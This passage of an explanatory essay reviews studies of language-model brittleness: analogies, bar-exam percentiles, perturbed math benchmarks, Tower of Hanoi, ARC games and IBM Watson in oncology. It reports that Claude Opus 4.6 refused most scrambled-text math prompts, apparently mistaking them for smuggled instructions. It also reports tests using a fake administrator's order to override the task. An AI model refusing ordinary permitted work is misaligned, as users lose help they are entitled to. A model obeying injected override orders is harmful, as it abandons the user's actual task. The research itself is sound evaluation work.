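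With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 such puzzles (58%), a score not significantly different from people's. It did about as well on a new alphabet that could not have been in its training data. Its mistakes also support the explanation. It missed nine of the ten puzzles of one type, and on those nine it had not used code to measure the gap between letters. It solved the tenth, where it had used code to do this.

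The experiment changed both GPT-4's ability to count and how much it could write. Webb and colleagues told the version that couldn't run code to give only the answer. The version with code was free to write out its reasoning at length, and usually did. Some of the improvement may have come from that freedom, just as GPT-4's arithmetic improved in the Microsoft tests when it wrote out the steps. Testing a version that could write out its reasoning but not run code would have separated the two effects.

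Lewis and Mitchell argue that the puzzles don't require counting, because a solver can see which letter follows b in an altered alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. When they asked GPT-4 for the next letter in an altered alphabet, it was right every time, and it was nearly always right about the previous letter. GPT-4 could therefore identify neighboring letters but failed to use that ability in analogies.

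When Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell in digit matrices from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original puzzles and 77% on the altered ones. Difficulty with counting can't explain this drop either. GPT-4 could locate the empty cell, so it had parsed the layout. It may have done better when the gap came last because solving the puzzle then means continuing the text, which language models are trained to do. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed the scores of people or models, so the models did not depend on familiar digits.

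The original study showed that GPT-3 could find and apply an abstract rule in a familiar setting, which was more than many critics had expected. Lewis and Mitchell showed that this ability did not carry over reliably when the setting changed. The reply showed that GPT-4 could do much better on the shuffled alphabets when it had a tool and room to work through the problem. Forecasters had reason to take that last result seriously, because developers were about to make both standard.

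### Analogies and newer models

The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3, a 2024 model from Anthropic, matched people on analogies that involved meaning, but GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models answered 83% to 91% of a set of analogy questions correctly and did better on these than on deduction.

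Early reasoning models could still fail on altered puzzles. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, 2025) tested two of them on text versions of Raven-style matrices. With longer rules, a wider range of values and uncertainty about what each cell contained, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, close to guessing, and that of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. A program built specially for such puzzles fell only from 98.6% to 88.0%, so the altered puzzles were solvable. But these changes made the puzzles harder, which moving the gap in a grid does not, and people would probably have lost some points too.

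Small models have trouble even with the normal alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small models, after seeing two examples, solved most puzzles that asked for the next letter but did worse when asked for the previous letter. One of them, from Google's Gemma family, always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the changed letter right only 24% of the time.

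None of these experiments tested the strongest models of 2026 on a shuffled alphabet. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still relied on Lewis and Mitchell's results for GPT models. Those results remain good evidence about the models tested, but they can't show that language models in general are unable to handle a new alphabet.

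### The 90th percentile

Lawyers in most American states have to pass the Uniform Bar Examination. Half the points come from multiple-choice questions and half from written work. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored near the bottom. The legal technology company Casetext and a centre at Stanford ran the test together and called the result "a watershed moment", according to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023).

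GPT-4 scored about 298 on the bar exam. A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so the same score can give very different percentiles depending on the group. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its percentile came from. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that it roughly matched a chart for people who took the Illinois bar exam in February, most of whom were retaking it after failing in July.

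He worked out where the same score would fall in other groups.

| People GPT-4 is compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

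The last row follows from the one above it. By Martínez's estimate, 62% of first-time takers scored below GPT-4, and 31% scored below 270, the most common pass mark. The share of those who passed that GPT-4 beat is therefore

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

His abstract gives 48%, the figure in his table for a score of 300. The estimates also assume that scores follow a bell curve, whose spread he had to infer from New York's pass rate, so they could easily be off by a few points. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected his conclusion. They had been more careful than OpenAI, mentioning the percentile only in a footnote and saying that it came from a recent chart.

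The right comparison group in the table depends on the question. GPT-4's score was comfortably above 270, which is enough to show that it could pass. For a comparison with working lawyers, the relevant group is the people who passed, and GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of that group. OpenAI's description of its percentiles as conservative was wrong for the bar exam.

### How good were the essays?

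Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part of the bar exam with GPT-4, which got 75.6% correct, compared with 75.7% in the original study. He could not confirm the essay score. Official graders train for the job, use a detailed guide for each question and practise on the same 30 essays until their marks agree. GPT-4's graders were lawyers on the research team, who compared its essays with good answers published by the state of Maryland. Nobody knows what marks those answers had received. The graders also knew at first which essays were GPT-4's, although independent lawyers later marked some without knowing.

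GPT-4's multiple-choice score depended on the instructions too. It got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given example questions and answers and a reminder that it was taking the bar exam. Among July test takers, those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles. Martínez varied the instructions but not the questions, so his study doesn't show how GPT-4 would perform on reworded questions.

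Even a flawless percentile on the bar exam would not show how well GPT-4 could practise law. People who pass have usually spent three years at law school, and employers assume many things about them that the exam doesn't test. For instance, candidates don't have to find court decisions, because the practical tasks supply all the materials. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Few people who know enough law to pass would invent a case and then insist that it was real, so there is no need to test human candidates for this.

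Forecasters could learn more from GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 than from its score alone. Martínez estimated that GPT-3.5 would have been at about the 1st percentile of July test takers and GPT-4 at the 68th, which he called an impressive leap. Anyone who dismissed GPT-4's result because the 90th percentile figure was inflated would have missed the improvement.

Later results on written legal answers, which had been GPT-4's weak point, suggest that the rise continued. In 2025 professors at the University of Maryland's law school reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had earned grades from A+ to B on eight of their final exams. Earlier models in similar studies had mostly received Bs and Cs. However, the exam questions came with the relevant facts already selected and set out, which is seldom true of a client's problem.

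## Mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles: how brittleness changed with reasoning models, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's o3, the model that earned those law-school grades, is a reasoning model. Researchers first saw how much writing out the working helps models when testing them on arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. These problems also suit brittleness tests, because a researcher can change the story or the numbers and still know the right answer.

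### Answers that show their working

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 math word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One problem is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. Language models of the time usually got such problems wrong when they had to answer immediately.

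In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked solutions before each question, which led the model to write out its own steps. When asked for a yearly number of pages, it wrote that 3 × 2 is 6 pages each time, 6 × 2 is 12 pages a week, and 12 × 52 is 624 pages a year. This method raised the score of Google's largest model on GSM8K from 18% to 57%. Written steps help because the model's earlier text becomes part of its input, so after writing "12 pages a week" it has only one multiplication left to do.

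Developers train reasoning models by having a model attempt many problems with known answers, then adjusting it to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

A written solution is better evidence than a bare answer because a reader can check each line. It is also more persuasive, because a series of short, confident steps looks like careful work even when one of them makes no sense.

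### Smaller kiwis

By 2024 the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested whether such scores survived changes to the questions. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. A simplified template might look like this:

```
NAME picks x kiwis on Friday and y on Saturday.
On Sunday NAME picks twice as many as on Friday.
How many kiwis does NAME have?      Answer: 3x + y
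```

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 50 versions of each of 100 math problems, changing the names and numbers each time. In one problem from their paper, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190.

Another version of the problem adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. Oliver picks the same number of kiwis, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is still 190. OpenAI's o1-mini worked through Friday, Saturday and Sunday step by step, explicitly subtracted the five smaller kiwis, and answered 185. Meta's much weaker Llama 3 8B made the same mistake.

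A third change made the problems longer. In one original problem, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longest version adds a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills, so the same call costs $18.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
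| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The effect of new names and numbers is weak evidence of brittleness in the stronger models. There were only 100 original problems, so a score of 96% has a standard error of about 2 points, and o1-preview's drop could easily be due to chance. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original analysis had ignored this uncertainty. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded, in a reply added to their appendix, that these differences are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

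"GSM-Symbolic" also stressed how much scores varied between its 50 test sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, and argued that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary like this. The study tested no pupils, but if one got 79% of answers right, as Gemma did on average, and slipped at random, her scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with 3 for Gemma.

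The irrelevant remark lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points and o1-preview's by 15, compared with their scores on the versions without it. Chance cannot explain these drops. For several models, seeing eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the remark, made no real difference.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps seen in training. The kiwi answer fits that description, since school problems seldom include a number that pupils shouldn't use. But the suggestion went too far as a claim about language models in general, because o1-preview still answered more than three-quarters of these problems correctly. The two added conditions, which would also make a problem harder for people, did not lower its accuracy.

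### New problems of the same kind

GSM8K has been on the web since 2021, so models may have scored well because they had seen its questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked this by having people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price would earn him $24. (It is $44.)

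The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people also solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 old ones and 4.4 new ones.

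The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K questions tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. But the leading models of early 2024 scored almost as well on the new problems as on GSM8K. Even Phi-2, a small model that dropped 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

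Contamination therefore inflated some scores but did not explain the ability itself. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose scores showed no sign of inflation. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone, so they inferred that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

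The results from GSM1k and the kiwi problems are compatible, because a model can solve a new problem written in the usual way and still fail when somebody adds a misleading remark.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 another group at Apple, which included several of the same researchers, published a study of reasoning models called *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It used four puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time.

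The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is there too. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. A program checked every move of every solution.

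Shojaee and colleagues compared models that wrote long reasoning with versions of the same models that did not. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better and wrote much less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both versions scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time but began to fail at eight.

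Each model wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, although it was usually well under its limit of 64,000 tokens. When the prompt included a method for solving the tower puzzle, so that the model only had to carry it out, the model still failed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

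### Output limits and an impossible river

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. It argued that the tests failed to distinguish reasoning from producing long lists, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. Its acknowledgments credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The first objection can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose each move takes about 10 tokens to write, and a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time.

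| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens to list them | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

At 13 disks the list of moves would no longer fit in 64,000 tokens, so a failure there shows nothing about reasoning. The limit can't directly explain failures at eight or ten disks, where the list does fit. The last column suggests a better explanation for part of the collapse. Even a solver that is equally reliable on every move will go from almost always succeeding to almost always failing as disks are added, because the solution needs more moves and one wrong move ruins it. This would also explain why supplying the method did not help, since a solver that knows the method can still slip.

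A constant error rate per move doesn't explain everything. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate also wouldn't make a model cut its reasoning short. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* suggests the models did so because they detected that a full answer would be too long. That is possible, but a model that stops early still hasn't solved the puzzle.

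The second objection is correct, but it doesn't explain every failure. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs of actors and agents, and with six or more pairs that puzzle is impossible to solve. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a rerun by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later in 2025, partly supported both sides. Even when the models could work through the tower puzzle a few moves at a time, so that they didn't have to write one long answer, they still went wrong at around eight disks. On river puzzles that had solutions, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Those large puzzles must have used a boat that holds at least four, which allows a simple repeated shuttle, so they are easier than their size suggests.

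The puzzles showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure without error, but did not show a general barrier to reasoning. Most people would also lose their place during 1,023 moves, though Shojaee and colleagues did not test people. A person who needed the list of moves would write a short program to print it, which the experiment did not let the models do.

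### Competition problems in scrambled text

By 2026 the leading models scored close to the maximum on GSM8K, and researchers moved on to AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed how the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems looked without changing the mathematics.

A short program could undo any of the 13 changes. One reversed the letters of every word, so that "the least prime" became "eht tsael emirp". Another put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. Others shuffled two problems together line by line, word by word or letter by letter, or wrote the text into a grid that had to be read down one column and up the next. The prompt included the rule and an instruction to restore the problem before solving it, except for "not not", which needs no explanation.

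| Model | Average drop over the 13 changes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Golikov and colleagues attribute Claude's drop to its refusal of most prompts that involved rearranged symbols. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions. A refusal is still a failure for somebody who wants the answer, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have decoded the text, so Claude's figure means something different from the others. Nemotron-7B, a small open model, did try to answer but failed.

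The open models did best when the words stayed whole and worst when the change broke them into letters. Common words are often a single token, and shuffling their letters turns that token into a string of unfamiliar fragments. Qwen3-30B scored 0% on the letter-by-letter mixture. Even Gemini had trouble with some layouts, scoring 99% on the 2024 problems when alternate lines ran backwards but 65% when the text ran up and down in columns.

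Golikov and colleagues describe the changes as trivial for a person with pen and paper. The changes are simple, but copying several hundred letters out of a grid is tedious, and nobody measured how many mistakes people would make. The open models also had a limit of 32,000 tokens, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. On one grid, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right, so some of its attempts probably hit the limit.

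Old competition problems may also have leaked into training data. Shojaee and colleagues had noticed that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower, as would be expected if the models had trained on more of the older problems. A model that can identify a problem from a few decoded words might reproduce a memorised answer, which would make its drop look smaller than it should.

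In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues kept the wording of the problems unchanged but put several in one prompt and graded only the last. All the open models, which ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when it came after others. The leading commercial models were less affected. In the middle and late layers of the models examined, 10% to 16.5% of attention (the weight a network gives to earlier tokens) went to the previous problems while the model worked on the last one. This is consistent with misplaced attention causing the errors, but doesn't prove it.

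### Typos, spaces and quotation marks

Many users make typing errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from popular benchmarks by adding typos, splitting and joining words, inserting extra spaces and quotation marks, and rewording them. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models.

On multiple-choice questions, the most harmful change to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6 points, GPT-5's by about 9, and the open models' by between 7 and 9. Rewording lowered Claude's score by less than half a point but GPT-5's by almost 6. Quotation marks and blank lines around the question hardly affected GPT-5 but lowered the score of the small Llama 3.1 8B by nearly 22 points. A single type of change reordered the six open models 63% of the time, so a small lead on a leaderboard may depend on how the questions are formatted.

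These figures come from the most damaging change in each group, so a typical change does less harm. Typos were also more frequent than in ordinary messages, since the default setting gave every word a 50% chance of getting one. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check that the altered questions still contained what a reader needed, and this check found only five failures in 2,400. Three experts checked a smaller sample and mostly agreed with the model. But nobody tested people on the altered questions, and they might also lose a few points on a physics problem with half the words misspelled.

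Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting that many developers choose to save money. The result is therefore relevant to those developers' products, but it probably understates what GPT-5 could do with more time to work through the question.

Claude Opus 4.5 was tested on the most harmful changes to words, both answering directly and writing out its answers step by step. Writing out the steps made it more accurate overall but not much less sensitive to typos. The loss from the changes shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

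### Hard questions and unlucky wordings

A wrong answer may mean that the question is too hard for the model, or that the model knows the answer and the wording threw it off. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by asking every question in several versions. They score each answer Y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of the scores into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

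Here D stands for the question and P for the version of it. The first part measures how much the average score varies between questions, which reflects difficulty. The second measures how much the score varies between versions of the same question, averaged over all the questions. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

In this invented example, a model answers four questions in four versions each:

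| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Reworded | Average | Variance between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average of the last column is 0.125, and the variance of the four averages is also 0.125, which together equal the total. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.25, or 50%. The result of a conventional test, using only the originals, would have been 75%.

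Romanou and colleagues found that the wording accounted for about half the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models.

The brittleness score is the share of the variance that comes from wording, not a count of mistakes, so it is easy to misread. If a much better model gets 15 of the 16 answers right and misses only the version of question D with typos, its total variance is about 0.059, of which 0.047 comes from wording. Its brittleness score is therefore 80%, which is worse than the first model's even though it makes far fewer mistakes, because no question is consistently hard for it any more. Readers need the accuracy figures to interpret the score.

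The wording part can also include randomness. Romanou and colleagues asked each version only once, so if a model sometimes answers the same text differently, the formula counts that variation as an effect of the wording. They therefore describe the wording part as an upper limit.

### Impossible premises and contradictory orders

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026), Golsefid turned the 100 school problems behind the kiwi study into 4,473 altered tests. The study covered OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, none of which was a leading model by then.

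Most of the tests changed the wording, spelling or layout of a problem, or added irrelevant material, without changing the correct answer. These changes had little effect on the two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. O4-mini got 98% of the unaltered problems right, and its scores on the altered ones, weighted towards the heaviest changes, stayed between 96.5% and 99%. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 89% to 68% when the problems contained irrelevant sentences.

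The 96.6% that o4-mini scored with irrelevant sentences added looks like a large improvement on o1-mini's 66% with remarks such as the one about small kiwis. The comparison is rough because, although the problems came from the same source, the sentences added for o4-mini were different and may have been less misleading. The weakness persisted in small models and other languages. Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Plus-BN*, found that irrelevant details in Bangla problems lowered the scores of small reasoning models by 14 to 20 points and those of other small models by up to 41.

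All four models in Golsefid's study did worse when the problem came with contradictory instructions. These ranged from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to a fake administrator's order to override the task. O4-mini scored 87% on these tests and Phi-4-mini 56%. Some of the errors come from following the wrong instruction rather than from bad arithmetic, and it isn't always obvious which of two conflicting instructions in a message the user means.

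The clearest failures came from problems with an impossible premise. For example, a problem might ask how many sweets are left after children take 30 from a jar that holds 20. The two OpenAI models and Gemini pointed out the impossibility only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, pointed it out 47% of the time, and Golsefid doesn't explain why.

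The prompt's instruction to give a final number in a fixed format may have encouraged the models to produce one. This can't be the whole reason, because with the same prompt they recognised 92% to 95% of the problems that lacked necessary information. Unlike a missing quantity, an impossible one doesn't stop the calculation. GPT-4o mini judged the responses, including its own, and Golsefid acknowledges that nobody compared its judgements with human ones.

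Children make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, and most of the pupils worked out a number. Both the pupils and the models had learned from school problems, which always have an answer and give numbers that are meant to be used. Such mistakes don't show that the models will never be able to reason, any more than they showed this about the pupils, but they matter to anyone who relies on a model to catch a mistake in a question.

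### How the results fit together

At first sight these studies disagree about whether brittleness is nearly gone or as bad as ever.

| Study | Model and setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | o1-preview | irrelevant remark | 93% to 77% |
| Golikov and colleagues | GPT-5.4, highest effort | scrambled text, rule supplied | average drop of 3% |
| Golikov and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | scrambled text, rule supplied | average drop of 47% |
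| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | typos, split or joined words | 9 points at worst |
| Golsefid | o4-mini | rewording, noise, layout | under 2 points |
| Golsefid | o4-mini | impossible premise | notices 7% to 8% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. On the same scrambled problems, GPT-5.4 lost very little accuracy, while Qwen3-30B lost about half. Results from a small open model are therefore a poor guide to how a leading model will perform.

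The amount of reasoning probably matters too. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting lost less on barely legible text than GPT-5 at its lowest setting lost on typos. A model that reasons more can first restore the text and then solve the problem. But the two tests used different models and questions, and in one of them the model was told about the change in advance. The step-by-step test on Claude Opus 4.5, which held the model constant, showed only a small benefit. Settling the question would require running one reasoning model at several levels of effort on the same altered questions, which none of these studies did.

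The strongest models now cope well with surface changes to a problem when they have room to reason. They do worse when they should question the task itself, and more arithmetic doesn't help with that. In Golsefid's study, o4-mini was no better than GPT-4o mini at spotting an impossible premise, though it was better at nearly everything else.

### Games without instructions

All these tests alter problems of a familiar type. The ARC tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, instead require the solver to discover each task's rule. In the early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, the best reasoning models scored below 10%, although people had solved every task in it. Less than a year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored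 about 77%.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model at launch scored 0.5%. The foundation later reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

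On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information is available to the model during a long game.

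The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing Astra with other models or with the 0.5% of March. The 99.9% score measures what the model can do with software that suits it. It also suggests that Astra lost the 37 points missing from the lower score mainly because of how it kept track of the game, not because the games were too hard for it. OpenAI described the test as saturated, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had general intelligence.

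Scores on unfamiliar games rose to 99.9% within six months of March, so the March scores were not proof that language models cannot deal with anything new. But the 99.9% score doesn't establish that brittleness is over. None of the studies of altered questions included Astra, and a high score on unfamiliar games doesn't show whether it would object to a question in which 30 sweets are taken from a jar of 20.

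## Medical question answering: from IBM Watson to chatbots, 2011 to 2026

Patients often leave out a fact or start from a mistaken assumption, and a wrong answer can injure them, so a program that answers every question as asked is risky in medicine. IBM entered the medical market after its computer system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Ferrucci, who led the project, watched the match at IBM's research laboratory on 14 January 2011, a month before it aired (Ferrucci, 2013).

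### How Watson chose an answer

On *Jeopardy!*, a host reads out a clue, and the first player to press a button may answer. Players win money for a right answer and lose it for a wrong one, so they have to judge how likely they are to be right before they press. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) described how IBM's Watson made that judgment. One clue in the paper was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

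1. Watson analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer it called for, in this case a man.
2. It searched a large store of encyclopedias, newswire articles and other texts, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. It had no access to the web during play.
3. A quick check cut the list to about 100.
4. It searched again for each remaining candidate, adding the name to the words of the clue. One sentence it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."
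5. More than 50 scoring programs rated how well such passages supported each candidate.
6. It combined the scores to rank the candidates and estimate how likely the best one was to be right.

Programs that compared the wording gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, because both names appear in the sentence. A program that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher, because the clue describes the man who was pardoned. Other programs checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, they ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and kept Cervantes.

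In simplified form, the last step gave each score x_i a weight w_i and turned the total into a confidence:

s = w_0 + Σ w_i x_i

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. IBM's team set the weights by running the system on about 25,000 old clues with known answers. Watson pressed the button only if its confidence was above a threshold that depended on the state of the game.

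Ferrucci's team showed why a system needs to identify which clues it can answer by comparing two imaginary systems that can each answer 40% of the clues. If both attempt half the clues, the system that cannot identify the ones it can answer gets 40% of its attempts right, while the system that can gets 80% right. By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of clues and get about 85% of those right.

Watson won the televised Jeopardy! match easily, with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600. On the final clue of the first game, which all players must answer, it gave "Toronto" in the category "US Cities". Its confidence was so low that it would not have answered an ordinary clue.

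Earlier tests had given some evidence of how well the method transferred. In 2008 the system got more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues right but only about 35% of the more simply worded questions in a US government evaluation. After the team added components for the government questions and retrained the weights on those questions, it scored over 60%. Ferrucci and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the design could adapt. But the team had adapted it using a supply of questions with agreed answers, which is hard to find in cancer treatment.

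### "To eradicate cancer"

On 18 October 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it was using Watson for "its mission to eradicate cancer". The release, MD Anderson (2013), described a new era in which cognitive systems "understand" the context of users' questions. The quotation marks around "understand" are in the original, which used none for its claim that Watson could process information "similar to the way people think".

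MD Anderson expected its Oncology Expert Advisor to compare a patient's records with the medical literature and suggest treatments. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said it would also match patients automatically to clinical trials. In *The future of cancer treatment and research*, published in November 2013, the hospital told patients that its doctors would "soon" use the tool, first for leukaemia and eventually in all its clinics.

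Expectations outside the hospital were at least as high. According to Vuori (2023), a business-school case study, senior managers and the media claimed that Watson would soon diagnose better than the sharpest doctors. In June 2017 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, predicted on CNBC that Watson would diagnose and treat most of the diseases behind 80% of the world's cancer, as reported in a press article reposted by Low (2018).

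IBM executives made a narrower claim to the medical news site STAT that year. They said that by the end of 2017, Watson would offer guidance on treating 12 cancers that account for 80% of the world's cases. Suggesting treatments for a cancer that doctors have already diagnosed is a much smaller task than both diagnosing and treating it. Anyone who heard only Rometty's version would have expected far more than IBM was building.

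The forecast had a better basis than Colby's in 1966. IBM had tested Watson on thousands of new clues, and its engineers had named medicine as a possible use before the match. But the quiz tested short factual questions with one right answer. In IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* (2015), the Watson engineer Mike Barborak said the quiz system could not, for example, usefully answer a patient who supplied a medical record of several hundred pages and asked what was wrong.

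### The project in Houston

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 and extended it twelve times. MIT Technology Review reports that MD Anderson ended up paying IBM $39 million under a contract first set at $2.4 million. The whole project cost $62.1 million.

Auditors from the University of Texas found that as of September 2016, doctors were not using the system to treat patients, and nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. According to CIO, IBM had stopped supporting the pilot version and agreed that it was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use". MM&M reported that IBM defended the tool after the audit became public, saying that its recommendations had matched experts' 90% of the time and that the hospital could have deployed it. That figure came from the seller and doesn't show how serious the mismatches were in the other 10% of cases.

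Engadget (2017) stressed that the technology was not necessarily to blame. Watson had impressed doctors, but the project had switched from leukaemia to lung cancer, and the hospital had changed its medical-records software, so Watson needed an overhaul to work with it. The information in the system was also out of date.

Chin told STAT about two problems that better management would not have solved. Doctors' notes are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes, and her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to extract the important facts, which was much harder than they had expected. The larger problem was that Watson had too few patients to learn from. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer are not many once researchers divide them by how they responded to each drug, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more.

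### One hospital's preferences, sold worldwide

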